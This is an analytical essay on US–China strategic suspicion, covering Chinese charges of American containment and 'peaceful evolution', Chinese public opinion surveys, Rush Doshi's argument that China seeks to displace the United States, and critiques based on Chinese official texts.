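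The belief has still had practical effects. Wang lists tighter limits on what Chinese citizens can read, sanctions on American officials and organisations, more political education, and laws to stop foreigners from encouraging dissent. He also attributes some of China's assertiveness abroad, for instance in the South China Sea, to the Party's wish to show that Americans can't intimidate it.

### The bargain over two orders

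Even if Chinese leaders had suspected subversion since 1989, they got on reasonably well with the United States for almost thirty years. Wang argues that the relationship depended on two orders, the one the Party maintains inside China and the international one that the United States leads. Until 2017, he says, the two governments had an unspoken understanding that the United States would not openly try to destabilise China's internal order and China would not intentionally weaken the American-led order abroad. Within those limits, they built up so much trade and so many civic links that each came to depend on the other, and they worked together on terrorism and climate change.

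Wang dates the breakdown to 2017, Trump's first year in office. The Trump administration was openly hostile to China and vilified the Communist Party, and Wang thought Biden changed the tone more than the substance. He also holds China partly responsible. In his view, the United States now seemed determined to weaken the Party, while China seemed intent on defying American leadership of global institutions and Western values more broadly.

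The two governments never wrote this bargain down, and Wang cites no official on either side who described the relationship this way. Almost all of his cases of a suspected hidden American hand date from the years when the bargain was supposed to be in force, which seems to contradict it. The word "openly" removes part of the contradiction, since the Party could suspect Americans of quiet subversion and still value a president who did not make it his declared policy. A simpler explanation is that China needed American trade and investment and put up with the American conduct it objected to.

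Not all American politicians would recognise the bargain either. *Trump's National Security Strategy Lays Out a Pragmatic China Strategy* (Raleigh, 2025) recounts how the Trump administration blamed its predecessors of both parties for believing that capital, technology and market access would liberalise the Party. If they did believe this, they expected trade to change the Party gradually and had not accepted its rule as permanent, which is close to what the Party means by peaceful evolution.

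Wang wanted to restore the understanding, using the Chinese term "mutual respect". Americans would have to accept that the Party is popular and its hold on power unshakable, and the Chinese would have to accept that the United States will remain the strongest influence on the global order. Wang had reported in 2012 that China's leaders gave that order no credit for their country's success, but in 2021 he told them his own view, which was that it had greatly benefited China.

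### From private belief to official language

On 6 March 2023, Xi Jinping met private business owners and other delegates during China's annual parliamentary session. CCTV's *习近平在看望参加政协会议的民建工商联界委员时强调 正确引导民营经济健康发展高质量发展* (2023), the official Chinese account of the meeting, is mostly about encouraging private companies. While reviewing the previous five years, Xi said that American-led containment and encirclement had brought China challenges of unprecedented severity. He then mentioned the pandemic and pressure on the domestic economy. The much shorter official English version leaves out the sentence about the United States. That could be ordinary trimming, though it was the one sentence that made news abroad.

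Xi was speaking to businesspeople after a year in which the economy grew by only 3 per cent, so he had a reason to mention foreign pressure whether or not he thought it the main cause of the slow growth. But Chinese leaders rarely criticise another country by name. Scott Kennedy, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said in Michigan Public's *China accuses U.S. of containment and warns of potential conflict* (2023) that Xi's words set a tone other Chinese officials would have to follow.

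The next day, the foreign minister, Qin Gang, told reporters that what the Americans called competition was really "all-round containment and suppression, a zero-sum game of life and death". The Biden administration had proposed "guardrails" to keep the rivalry from turning into conflict. Qin said these meant that China must not fight back when the Americans hit or scolded it. An official who holds this view sees an American offer to manage the competition as part of the containment.

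Two years later, on 12 May 2025, the State Council Information Office made the charge in a policy document, *China's National Security in the New Era*. Jamestown Foundation's *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History* identifies it as the first Chinese white paper devoted to national security. *Key role of national security stressed* (Cui, 2025), a report in the state-owned China Daily, summarised the white paper's claim that "anti-China forces" were pursuing containment, suppression and encirclement and trying to "Westernize and fragment the nation". Wang had attributed a belief in these last two aims, *xihua* and *fenhua*, to the Party four years earlier.

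The white paper does not name the United States in this passage. Elsewhere it accuses "some countries" of waging tariff, trade, technology and public opinion wars on China. Scobell and He (2026), in *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong*, are certain that this refers to the United States. They also point out that the white paper calls the Party's hold on power "the most fundamental thing" in national security. They conclude that China's leaders are acting on a genuine fear that the United States intends to break up the country and end Party rule.

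They take the fear as genuine because Chinese leaders say much the same in material meant for foreigners as in material meant for their own officials, which is better evidence than one speech would be. The government issued only a short English abstract of the white paper, which also suggests that it wrote the paper more for Chinese readers than for foreign ones. But a government that found the foreign threat useful for discipline at home would repeat it just as consistently, so consistency alone can't show how afraid Chinese leaders are.

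### What the Chinese public believes

Surveys show that many ordinary Chinese people share this belief. A Tsinghua University team that included Da Wei, Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao questioned adults in mainland China online for fifteen days in April 2024, with quotas for sex, age, region and urban or rural residence, and kept 2,662 valid responses. In the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2024), 87.6 per cent agreed that the United States was trying to contain China's development. (Scobell and He give the figure as 87.5.) Respondents could choose more than one statement about American strategy. More than 40 per cent thought the United States was attempting peaceful evolution, and more than 40 per cent thought it did not want war or military competition with China. Only 8.2 per cent chose healthy competition, which is roughly how the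 Biden administration described its policy.

These figures describe a well-educated part of the public. About 85 per cent of the respondents had a university or vocational college education, only 7 per cent were over sixty, and fewer than 3 per cent were civil servants. The survey can't show what a Politburo member or an army planner thinks. The Tsinghua centre also lists explaining China's policy positions to foreigners among its purposes, but an American-run poll found similar views. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* reports that 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said the United States was not a friend.

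Scobell and He take the Tsinghua result as a sign that public and elite opinion agree, but the two differ in emphasis. The researchers also asked how the United States most seriously challenged China's internal stability. About 46 per cent chose the effect of American economic policy on the international system, and 35 per cent chose American military power and alliances. Only about 7 per cent chose democracy and human rights, with a similar share for American cultural values. Party leaders, as Wang describes them, would probably have ranked subversion much higher.

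The next edition, the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), used 2,000 valid responses from July and September 2025. The share who thought the United States sought to contain China's development and rise fell to 78.84 per cent, and the share who saw healthy competition rose to about 13 per cent. The fall in suspicion is surprising because the two countries had spent much of that year in a tariff war. It may not reflect a real change in opinion, since the researchers had changed some of the answer options and had some respondents read news articles before answering questions about the United States.

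People who read a negative news article rated the United States at 35 out of 100 on average, compared with 41 for those who read nothing and 48 for those who read a positive one. A neutral article had about the same effect as a positive one, raising the average to 50. If a single article can change the answers this much, years of state-managed news have probably influenced them too. The public's agreement with the leaders is therefore not independent confirmation that the leaders are right.

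### Where Chinese scholars differ

Few prominent Chinese scholars publicly dispute that the United States is trying to limit China's rise. They disagree more about how permanent the effort is and how China should respond. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences takes one of the harsher views. *China's Response to American-led "Containment and Suppression"* (Hass, 2023) quotes him describing American hostility as a new "Yellow Peril" combined with a "Red Scare", rooted in colonial history and racism. If he is right, changes in Chinese policy would do little to end that hostility.

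Sun Chenghao, who co-wrote the 2024 survey, gives a more measured account in Isobel Li's interview, *The Sun Never Sets on U.S.-China Rivalry w/ Sun Chenghao*. He says that until the late 2010s Chinese policymakers thought they could avoid a contest with the United States by being careful. They did not let even the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 redefine the relationship, because China needed time and access to world markets. The trade war and technology restrictions of Trump's first term persuaded many of them that competition had arrived "whether China likes it or not".

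Qin Gang said that competition was a false name for containment, but Sun accepts that competition is real and long-term, and wants the two governments to keep it out of some areas. He explains that Chinese officials avoid the American term "strategic competition" because they fear that once it becomes the only description of the relationship, the whole relationship will become zero-sum. Wu Xinbo, another Chinese scholar, speaks of "process management", meaning steps to stop the rivalry from turning into conflict while each country works on its own weaknesses.

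Scholars close to the security services use harsher language. On the day Trump landed in Beijing in May 2026, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank under the Ministry of State Security, published a report on how the two countries could coexist. The report said that relations had reached a "strategic stalemate". War on the Rocks' *Lost in Translation* traces the phrase to Mao's 1938 lectures on protracted war, where it means the stage at which neither side can win outright and the weaker one uses the time to build its strength. The think tank expected coexistence but did not expect American pressure to end.

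### A softer American strategy

In early December 2025, the Trump administration published a National Security Strategy that came close to the American half of Wang's bargain. Trivium China's *Washington reframes competition with China in latest national security strategy* (2025) noted that the administration now described the contest with China as economic and technological, no longer as a clash of political systems. The strategy endorsed non-interference, dropped the promotion of democracy and human rights, and no longer named China as the main foreign policy challenge. If Chinese distrust came mainly from fear of subversion, these changes should have reduced it.

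Li (2026) found that Chinese think tanks and commentators began responding to the 2025 U.S. National Security Strategy within hours (*What the 2025 U.S. National Security Strategy Reveals About China's Foreign-Policy Expert Ecosystem*). The Chinese government said very little. Shijie Wang (2025) thinks officials wanted to keep their options open for a bargain at the next Trump–Xi summit (*Beijing Sees Opportunity in U.S. National Security Strategy*).

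Case, Harvey and Ditter (2025) concluded in *Beijing Starts to Unpack the US National Security Strategy* that many well-connected Chinese experts expected a major adjustment of American priorities, possibly one that would redefine relations with China. But according to Shijie Wang, Chinese analysts attributed the change to American decline. In their view, the United States had become gentler because it was weaker and could no longer avoid dealing with China, so it might still have wished to hold China back.

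Other Chinese commentators disagreed about the direction of the change. Caixin Global's *Trump's US China Doctrine Shifts From Offense to Defense* (2025), a commentary in the Chinese business press, argued that Washington had given up on permanent global dominance. Two days later, Caixin Global's *The New Era of US-China Institutional Rivalry* (2025) argued the opposite, that the rivalry was entering a deeper and more institutionalised phase. Diao Daming of Renmin University, quoted in ThePrint, saw mostly a continuation of Trump's America First policy. Sun Chenghao reported that some scholars thought Washington was still competing with China but narrowing the competition to economics, technology and a few flashpoints such as Taiwan.

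Brookings' *How China reads the 2025 U.S. National Security Strategy* found that Chinese analysts widely regarded the strategy as a transitional document that reflected American domestic politics. That reading was sensible, because the president who signed it had also presided over the turn to open rivalry in 2017, and his successor could replace it. The administration had also declared that the Middle East no longer dominated American foreign policy, but within months a war with Iran showed how little a written strategy might bind the president.

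By September 2026, Trump and Xi were on friendly terms, but the Tsinghua scholars Yan Xuetong and Sun Xuefeng still called the United States "the top strategic threat", according to the Brookings article on Trump and Beijing. In November, Minval Politika's *Китай готовится к завершению эпохи разрядки*, a Russian version of a Foreign Affairs article, described an unspoken consensus in Beijing that American hostility would return after Trump left office, if not before. Chinese experts who expect this may be right about American politics, but this expectation also means that nothing Trump does now could do much to change their minds about the United States.

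### How well the charge fits American conduct

American officials have answered both charges. The Biden administration said repeatedly that it wanted to compete with China and to keep talking so that competition did not become conflict. In autumn 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, added that it did not expect a "transformative end state" like the collapse of the Soviet Union. ChinaFile's *Does America Have an End Game on China?* (2023) pointed out that competition describes a situation, not a goal. Sullivan and Kurt Campbell, later Biden's chief Asia official, had made the same criticism before they took office. Chinese officials who hear that the United States wants neither containment nor a Soviet-style collapse may reasonably ask what outcome it does want.

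In March 2021, Biden said that China aimed to become the leading, wealthiest and most powerful country in the world, and that this was "not going to happen on my watch". The reason he gave was that "the United States is going to continue to grow and expand", which is a promise to stay ahead of China, although the first part of the remark sounds like a promise to hold China back. These are different policies, even if both leave China in second place.

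Several American actions fit containment well. Hass lists the partnerships that Chinese leaders see as hemming them in: the AUKUS security pact with Australia and Britain, the "Quad" with Australia, India and Japan, and a three-way arrangement with Japan and South Korea. In early 2023 the United States gained access to more bases in the Philippines, and in December 2025 it announced an $11 billion arms package for Taiwan, its largest ever. American controls on AI chips are meant to keep a particular technology from China. The Trump administration called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" in its AI Action Plan of July 2025.

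Most of these acts have another plausible explanation, so they do not prove that the United States seeks to contain China. Governments that fear China's growing navy have their own reasons for wanting American help, and Washington would arm and reassure them even if it did not care how fast China's economy grew. The tariffs are even weaker evidence. Trump raised those on China to 125 per cent in April 2025, but he also imposed tariffs on allies. The chip controls and the call for technological dominance are harder to explain in other ways, because both directly concern how far China is allowed to advance.

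The history of trade is the best evidence against a long-standing policy of containment. American companies invested in China for decades, and before the pandemic American universities had nearly 400,000 students from the mainland. By Wang's figures, China's economy was on course to reach about 71 per cent of the size of America's in 2021, whereas the Soviet Union's had been less than half in the early 1980s. If the United States was trying to keep China weak all that time, it failed badly, and American investment helped China grow. Many Chinese people seem to recognize this. In the 2025 Tsinghua survey, 32 per cent said China had gained more than the United States from trade between the two countries since China joined the World Trade Organization, and only 9 per cent said the United States had gained more.

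Those decades are much weaker evidence against the charge of peaceful evolution. In a later passage that Scobell and He quote, Wang says Chinese elites believe that Washington has more tools to influence China than it ever had against the Soviet Union. Student exchanges and joint ventures are hard to reconcile with containment, but an official who fears subversion can count them among those tools.

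The evidence for China's two charges, that the United States seeks to contain it and to change its political system through "peaceful evolution", has shifted over time. Before 2017 there was little evidence that the United States was holding back China's economy, but American leaders did hope that trade would change its politics. By late 2025 the Trump administration had stopped promoting democracy in China, while the American government was still restricting some of the technology that Chinese companies could buy. A Chinese official who treats containment and peaceful evolution as one plan can find support for it in either period, though the earlier evidence supports the charge of peaceful evolution and the later evidence supports the charge of containment.

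## The American case that China seeks to displace the United States

Wang Jisi's version of the Chinese case consists largely of American actions, from the sanctions of 1989 to arms sales to Taiwan. Americans who believe that China seeks to displace the United States also point to Chinese actions, but they rely heavily on what Party leaders have told their own officials. *The long game* (Doshi, 2021) makes the most detailed case of this kind. Rush Doshi, a former Brookings fellow, was working on China policy for Biden's National Security Council by the time the book came out.

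Doshi argues that China has been trying to displace the United States since the Cold War ended, first in Asia and now worldwide, by means short of war. He calls this a grand strategy, by which he means military, economic and political efforts that a government deliberately coordinates. He thinks most great powers never manage this, so his claim is much stronger than saying that Chinese leaders would like their country to be number one. The sceptics he names include Wang Jisi, who doubted that any strategy the Chinese could devise "by racking our brains" would cover all of the country's interests.

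### How a challenger displaces a leading power

Doshi begins with how a leading power, or hegemon, gets other states to do what it wants. It can force them (coercion), reward them (inducement), or persuade them that it has a right to lead (legitimacy). In Asia, for example, the United States has a navy that can close sea routes, a huge market it can open or shut, and allies who mostly want it to stay.

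A rising state first tries to weaken the hegemon's hold over it, which Doshi calls "blunting". This has to come first because a hegemon that can still cut off the state's trade or sink its fleet can stop anything more ambitious. The rising state then turns to "building", acquiring its own means of coercing, rewarding and leading its neighbours. Once it is fairly secure in its home region, it can pursue "expansion", which is blunting and building across the whole world.

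In Doshi's account, China changes strategy when its leaders change their perception of American power and the American threat, whether or not that perception is accurate. Mastro (2022), a Stanford specialist on the Chinese military, separates this perception into two variables in *China's Grand Strategy*, a review of Doshi's book: the gap in power between the two countries and the threat that China feels. In the 1980s the gap was enormous, but China saw the United States almost as an ally against the Soviet Union and accommodated it. China turned to quiet blunting when the threat seemed to rise and the gap stayed wide, and began to build when the gap seemed to shrink.

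The model's testable prediction is that Chinese strategy should change soon after the Party reassesses the United States, whoever is in charge. Doshi disagrees with the many analysts who attribute China's assertiveness to Xi Jinping's personality. His best evidence is that the turn to building began under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao.

### The three periods

The first period, which Doshi dates from 1989 to 2008, began with three shocks. The Tiananmen protests made American ideas look dangerous to the Party. The Gulf War of 1991 showed what American weapons could do to Iraq's army, which Chinese military writers noticed was similar to China's. The Soviet collapse then removed the enemy China and the United States had shared. Party leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary but far too strong to challenge openly, so they followed Deng Xiaoping's guideline of "hiding capabilities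 and biding time".

The Chinese navy stopped preparing to hold distant waters and concentrated on keeping the Americans out of nearby ones. It put off buying aircraft carriers, which were expensive and easy to sink, and acquired mines, submarines and an anti-ship ballistic missile. China also joined regional bodies such as Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation, which it feared Washington might use to organise Asia against it, and then slowed their work from the inside. Congress could threaten to withdraw the normal tariff treatment on which Chinese exporters depended. China removed that threat by negotiating permanent trading status rather than by trading less with the United States.

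The second period began with the financial crisis of 2008. In 2009, Hu told a conference of Chinese ambassadors that power in the world had shifted greatly, and he called on the country to "actively accomplish something", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Review of Rush Doshi's "The Long Game"*. China went ahead with aircraft carriers, marines and overseas facilities. It founded its own international institutions, including the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, instead of only joining those of other countries, and it lent heavily for ports and railways through the Belt and Road Initiative.

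Doshi dates the third period from 2016, when Britain voted to leave the European Union and Americans elected Donald Trump. Party leaders concluded that the West was in retreat, and from 2017 Xi spoke of "great changes unseen in a century". They also thought that Washington was finally recognizing the challenge from China. Doshi believes China's leaders now aim to displace the United States as the leading state by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. He also attributes this shift partly to the West's poor response to the coronavirus, but the pandemic began more than three years after the Brexit vote and can only have strengthened a change already under way.

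Doshi thinks that if the strategy succeeded, American troops might leave Japan and South Korea, the American navy might leave the western Pacific, and Taiwan would come under Beijing's rule. China would also have partial control over large parts of the developing world. This is his own projection, assembled from many sources, and he acknowledges that no single document sets out the whole strategy.

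### Party documents and how Doshi ranks them

Doshi spent several years building a searchable collection of memoirs, biographies and daily records of senior Chinese officials from libraries, bookshops in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and Chinese online sellers. He gives most weight to set phrases that express a consensus of the leadership. Among these, the Party line ranks highest, followed by guidelines and then policies. "Hiding capabilities and biding time" was a guideline, so officials in every ministry had to follow it, unlike a professor's article on the same subject.

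An appendix to the book sorts its sources into five types by authority. Mastro disagrees with much of the book but praises the appendix because it lets other scholars check the work.

Besides texts, Doshi examines whether China has institutions capable of carrying out a grand strategy and whether its behaviour fits one. He argues that the Party's centralised, Leninist structure lets it coordinate ministries, companies and the armed forces. By contrast, Lieberthal and Wang wrote in their 2012 report that Americans often overestimated how closely China's leaders directed such bodies. In China's behaviour, Doshi looks for choices that would be puzzling without such a strategy. For example, a government that joined a regional trade body for the sake of trade would want it to work, so China's habit of joining and then stalling needs another explanation.

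Official texts combined with later behavior are better evidence than a collection of alarming quotations. If a guideline changes in 2009 and the navy, the banks and the diplomats all change course in the following years, coincidence is less likely. But the ranking shows only how much authority a phrase had, not what it meant, and most criticism of the book concerns meaning.

### Where AI comes in

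AI is one of several technologies in Doshi's argument. In the third period he describes, China tries to take the lead in a "fourth industrial revolution" in technologies from AI to quantum computing. Doshi told a Senate committee in July 2020 that Party writers believe industrial revolutions decide which country leads the world. In their account, Britain gained an empire through steam power, and the United States became the hegemon by leading later revolutions. In a 2018 speech, Xi listed AI first among the technologies "gathering strength", called the next ten years "a key decade", and said that such changes gave China a chance to leapfrog.

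About two months later, a commentary on the website of *Study Times*, the journal of the Party's main training school, retold this history and said that the new technologies suited China's institutions and would help the country overtake, as a racing driver does on a bend. Doshi concluded that Chinese leaders saw competition in technology as a contest for world leadership, with companies' market shares only part of it. He still held this view in February 2025, after leaving the government for Georgetown University and the Council on Foreign Relations. He told a House committee that China "aims to win" the fourth industrial revolution, and named AI first among that revolution's technologies (Doshi 2025, *China as a Manufacturing Superpower*).

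The step from technology to world leadership is the weakest part of this argument. Doshi himself told the senators that Party officials were generally guarded on the point and that commentators and think tanks drew the connection. The *Study Times* author appears to have used a pseudonym. Wanting to lead in AI is also poor evidence of wanting to displace anyone, since American governments want to lead in it too. A Chinese leader who only feared dependence on American technology would have reason to spend just as much on AI. An official in Washington who accepts the argument anyway has reason to see a successful Chinese AI model as a step toward displacing the United States, and not only as a rival product.

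### Friedberg, Pillsbury and official Washington

Doshi was not the first to argue along these lines. He says his approach builds on careful, evidence-based works, including *A Contest for Supremacy* by the Princeton political scientist Aaron Friedberg. Friedberg's subtitle refers to a "struggle for mastery in Asia", a phrase Doshi borrows to say that the struggle is now global.

Michael Pillsbury, who had held several Pentagon posts, reached a wider audience with a more dramatic claim. In "The China Dream," the opening chapter of his 2015 bestseller *The Hundred-Year Marathon*, he writes that the Party has wanted China at the top of the global hierarchy since Mao took power in 1949. According to its publicity, the book draws on interviews with defectors and newly declassified documents to reveal a "secret strategy" to replace the United States by 2049. Defense News (2015) reports Pillsbury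 as saying that Chinese hawks advised their leaders to mislead American policymakers to obtain intelligence and military, technological and economic help.

Much of Pillsbury's evidence cannot be checked. In *A Secret Plot by an Ancient Civilization to Take Over the World*, Blanchette found no evidence of a secret plan in Pillsbury's book. He followed up the sources and found that many claims rested on private conversations and that several footnotes did not support the text. For example, Pillsbury writes that he first saw the "marathon" mentioned in a book by a Chinese colonel, but his note leads to a newspaper article that mentions it once. Pillsbury also retranslates *da tong*, a Confucian term for an ideal of universal harmony, as "an era of unipolar dominance".

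Doshi agrees that Pillsbury overstated his case and relied too much on anecdote and personal authority. He cites Blanchette and the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston in support. Johnston's 2019 article "Shaky Foundations" criticised the sources behind the Trump administration's thinking on China, but it appeared two years before Doshi's book and so is not a criticism of Doshi's documents.

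Doshi and Pillsbury both think that China aims to displace the United States by 2049, but they disagree about how it has pursued that goal. Pillsbury describes a single hidden plan that has run since 1949, which means that Chinese cooperation at any time since Mao may have been a trick. Doshi thinks the Party states its goal fairly openly and revises its strategy whenever it thinks the United States has become stronger or weaker. In his account, China really did treat the United States as a partner against the Soviet Union in the 1980s, and what Americans do can still change what China does.

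The general charge had become official American policy by the time Doshi's book came out. In his May 2022 speech, *The Administration's Approach to the People's Republic of China*, Secretary of State Antony Blinken called China the only country with the "intent to reshape the international order" and, increasingly, the power to do so. He said that Beijing had "announced its ambition" to become the world's leading power, but denied that the United States wanted to stop China's growth or change its political system.

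Some Republicans thought this did not go far enough. In *Pottinger and Gallagher Reply*, Matt Pottinger and Mike Gallagher, a former congressman, answer several critics, including Doshi, who had objected to their call for victory over China. They argue that Xi has already started a cold war and is trying to break up Western alliances everywhere. They agree with Doshi about China's ambitions but think the Biden administration was far too timid.

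The official US position has since softened. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, pointed out that the National Security Strategy of late 2025 rejected the goal of "permanent American domination of the entire world". If the United States no longer seeks to dominate the world, it has less reason to fear that China will displace it. But the Trump administration still wanted global dominance in technology, which is the part of Doshi's argument that concerns AI.

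### Stretched phrases

In *What Biden's Top China Theorist Gets Wrong* (2021), Ethan Paul, then at the Quincy Institute, accepted most of Doshi's history. He agreed that China had long seen the American-led order as its main threat and had worked for decades to limit its exposure. But he found Doshi's claims about China's global ambitions in the third period "overstated and imprecise".

Paul objected that Doshi read too much into a few phrases. Xi has said that China will become "a leading country" in national strength and international influence, and that it is moving closer to the centre of the world stage. In neither statement did Xi say that China wants to be the only superpower. Blinken went further than Xi when he said that China had announced its ambition to become *the* leading power. Chinese has no word for "a" or "the", so an English translator has to choose between "a leading country",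 which could share the top position with the United States, and "the leading country", which would replace it.

The same problem affects the statements of Lee Kuan Yew, the founder of modern Singapore, whom Doshi quotes at length. When an interviewer asked Lee whether China's leaders were serious about displacing the United States, he answered, "Of course. Why not?" But Lee, who knew those leaders personally, also said that China might want to share the century with the United States as "co-equals".

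Mastro found Doshi's use of sources on military bases selective. Some Chinese writers call for a global network, as he reports, but others regard America's bases as a strategic problem for China, and many doubt that fighting far from home is the best way to protect Chinese interests. Mastro thinks China's military remains focused on its own region, and that much of what it does elsewhere, such as building influence in developing countries, could serve regional aims.

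Doshi partly answers this. He acknowledges that China is unlikely to copy the American network of bases, and he argues that a vision of global leadership in a leader's speeches is strong evidence of ambition beyond Asia. His ranking of sources was meant to prevent cherry-picking, but it works less well for the third period because the most authoritative phrases are also the vaguest. Xi's phrase "great changes unseen in a century" doesn't refer to overtaking anyone, while the talk of "surpassing" the United States that Paul criticises comes from scholars. American and Chinese specialists had the same difficulty when they argued over Chinese texts again in 2025 and 2026.

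Paul also pointed out that China was still far behind the United States. In 2021 it had one official overseas base, against hundreds of American installations, and it spent about a third as much on defence. China was therefore a long way from displacing the United States, but these figures are weak evidence about what its leaders wanted.

### A plan visible only afterwards

Hindsight can make almost any series of decisions look like a plan. Mastro says that Doshi never shows that Chinese leaders intended from the start to blunt, then build, then expand. She suspects they were improvising, and recalls the maxim, popularised by Deng, about crossing a river by feeling for the stones. China also did some building while it was supposed to be only blunting, helping to found a forum with African states in 2000 and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation in 2001. Doshi replies that these bodies were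 much less developed than the later investment bank. The distinction is reasonable, but it also makes the boundary between the periods easier to defend.

Junyang Hu, then a master's student at the University of Chicago, made a related objection in the Oxford Political Review's *Why There Might Be No Long Game for China*. He thinks Doshi wrongly infers a strategy from China's catching up with the United States, when ordinary growth and America's internal divisions might have been enough. Hu also disputes Doshi's reading of "hiding capabilities and biding time". Doshi compares it to the legend of an ancient king who slept on brushwood and tasted gall to keep his desire for revenge alive. Hu thinks Deng simply wanted to concentrate on growth. China's economy was then about 6 per cent the size of America's, and nearly two-thirds of Chinese people were poor.

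This criticism is fair of the title, *The long game*, but less fair of Doshi's model, which requires only a lasting goal and leaders who adjusted their methods as they reassessed the United States, not a plan drawn up in 1989. Mastro grants that Deng, Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao each indicated that China's approach would change as American power changed. Hu announced his adjustment in 2009, before most of the building that Doshi attributes to it, so at least that part of the pattern is not hindsight.

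China's leaders did not say what they would do once they were stronger. Mastro's alternative explanation is that they wanted enough power to be free to decide later. A government with that aim would also have hidden its capabilities while it was weak and become more active after 2008.

### Defensive motives

Doshi borrows his framing of the question from Eyre Crowe, a British diplomat who in 1907 considered two explanations for Germany's behaviour. Either Germany had no coherent policy and was blundering, or it was deliberately seeking dominance, first in Europe and eventually in the world. Crowe chose a cautious version of the second, and historians still disagree about whether he was right. His two options leave out a state that has a coherent strategy but is mainly trying to protect itself.

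Paul thinks this describes much of China's conduct. In Doshi's own model, Chinese leaders start blunting American power because they are afraid, and sea mines along China's coast would make sense even if they had no ambition to lead. China's conduct in the first period therefore can't show whether its aims were defensive or ambitious.

China's aircraft carriers are better evidence of its aims. Mastro agrees with Doshi that a Chinese carrier would do little to deter the United States, and a Chinese military scholar recommended carriers for dealing with "trouble-making countries". If China only wanted to keep the Americans away, it would have done better to keep buying missiles. The carriers therefore support the charge that China wants to dominate its region, where it has territorial disputes with several neighbours, but they are little evidence of its aims in the rest of the world.

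Doshi argues against the defensive explanation by saying that American conduct hardly affected China's fear. For decades the United States helped China grow and join international institutions, yet senior Chinese officials kept writing in Party texts about containment and peaceful evolution. Pottinger and Gallagher quote this argument against Paul Heer, formerly the top Asia analyst in American intelligence, who they say treats Xi as mainly reacting to events. The persistence of the fear is a good reason to doubt that reassurance would work quickly. But it does not show that China's aims are offensive, because China could still be acting out of fear.

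Paul thinks the welcome was less generous than Doshi suggests. He believes China would have accepted permanent American dominance only if it became a democracy or decided that resistance was hopeless. The Party calls these outcomes peaceful evolution and containment.

Doshi rejects both confrontation and a grand bargain with China. He recommends that the United States blunt China's power in turn, spending less to do so than China spends building it. The United States would supply Taiwan, Japan and others with weapons that keep an enemy out, discourage countries from hosting Chinese bases, and join Chinese-led institutions partly to slow them down. In 2025 he also asked Congress for stronger export controls. Paul wrote that the future Doshi proposes "all but confirms that Beijing was right to fear American order all along".

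Pottinger and Gallagher say that Doshi expects much harsher pressure on China's economy to make Beijing more aggressive, whereas they think communist dictatorships become more aggressive when they feel comfortable. Doshi's history partly supports their view, since China became bolder in 2008 and 2016, when the United States looked weak. But in the same history, China first set out to blunt American power in 1989–91, when the United States looked strongest and most threatening.

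## The dispute over what Chinese texts reveal

Doshi worked from a small number of Party phrases, which he ranked by authority. Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) counted words across thousands of Chinese articles and speeches and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. *What Does China Want?*, published that summer in the journal *International Security*, found that China is a status quo power, meaning a state broadly content with its place in the international order. Much of official Washington takes China to be the opposite, a revisionist power. The article started an argument that was still going a year later.

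### What they counted

Kang and two colleagues collected about 12,000 articles and several hundred speeches by Xi Jinping, and used software to track China's stated goals over time. They drew on People's Daily, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee; Qiushi, a magazine that publicises the Party's latest policies; and speeches by Xi and other senior officials.

They focused on three expressions. "Struggle" (*douzheng*) is an old Communist word that sounds belligerent in English. "The rise of the East and the decline of the West" (*dongsheng xijiang*) sounds to many Americans like a plan to overtake them. "No intention to replace the United States" is the official denial of any such plan.

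According to a review posted with Sinica's interview of the three scholars, "struggle" overwhelmingly referred to domestic problems such as corruption, poverty and governance. An analyst who counts every "struggle" in a speech by Xi as a threat to foreigners is therefore mistaken, though the few uses about foreign affairs still matter.

In *What China Doesn't Want*, a shorter version of their argument for Foreign Affairs, Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) found the phrase about East and West in only 32 People's Daily articles. They call it descriptive, because it expresses a belief that China is gaining power while the United States and Europe are losing it. They add that Xi often followed it by saying that China did not intend to change or replace the United States.

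They also analysed the 176 speeches between 2012 and 2024 in which Xi referred to the United States. The dominant theme was cooperation, and Xi paired the United States with engagement and development more often than with confrontation. Finally, they read 290 speeches by Xi and his foreign ministers Yang Jiechi and Wang Yi, in Chinese and in English translation, and found no mention of wanting China to be a hegemon that could set global rules unilaterally. That is a rather strict definition of a hegemon, since a country can lead the world while setting its rules together with allies, as the United States has usually done.

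### Old claims and settled borders

Kang, Wong and Chan describe China's aims as unambiguous, enduring and limited. They think Chinese leaders have said plainly that they care about borders, sovereignty and foreign trade.

To show that these aims are enduring, they go back to the Qing dynasty, which ruled China until 1912. In 1895 the Qing negotiator Li Hongzhang told Japan that Taiwan was a province that China could not cede. The dashed line that marks China's claims in the South China Sea first appeared on an official map in 1948, a year before the Communists came to power. It had eleven dashes then, compared with nine today. If the claims are this old, neither Xi nor China's new strength created them.

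The three scholars found that China's claims have not grown to match its economy, which expanded from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023. Many theorists would expect otherwise, because they think a state wants more as it grows stronger. China does not claim almost four million square kilometres of former Qing territory now in Mongolia, Russia and Central Asia. It gave up land to North Korea in the 1960s and signed border treaties with Vietnam in 1999 and 2000.

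These territorial concessions are better evidence than the word counts because giving up land is a real sacrifice. But China made them when it was far weaker than it is now, so they are a poor guide to how it will use a modern navy. China's claim to Taiwan is old, but Taiwan governs itself, so a government that wants to rule it is not wholly content with the status quo. Kang and colleagues treat Taiwan as a special case because other governments have agreed, at least diplomatically, that it is Chinese. They conclude that the American military build-up in the Pacific is unnecessary and could provoke a needless war.

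### What the Party teaches its own citizens

An obvious objection to judging China's intentions from Chinese texts is that governments lie. Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter post defending the article, quotes a former Pentagon official who asked when reputable journals would stop publishing studies of Chinese intentions "based on their own propaganda".

Kang, Wong and Chan accept that nobody can tell from the words whether the stated goals are sincere. But they argue that Chinese primary schools teach these statements, so the statements are at least what the Party wants its own people to believe. Pekingnology adds that once the Party has taught 1.4 billion people that China does not seek hegemony, a leader who visibly sought it would suffer politically at home, even if no leader had ever meant what the Party taught.

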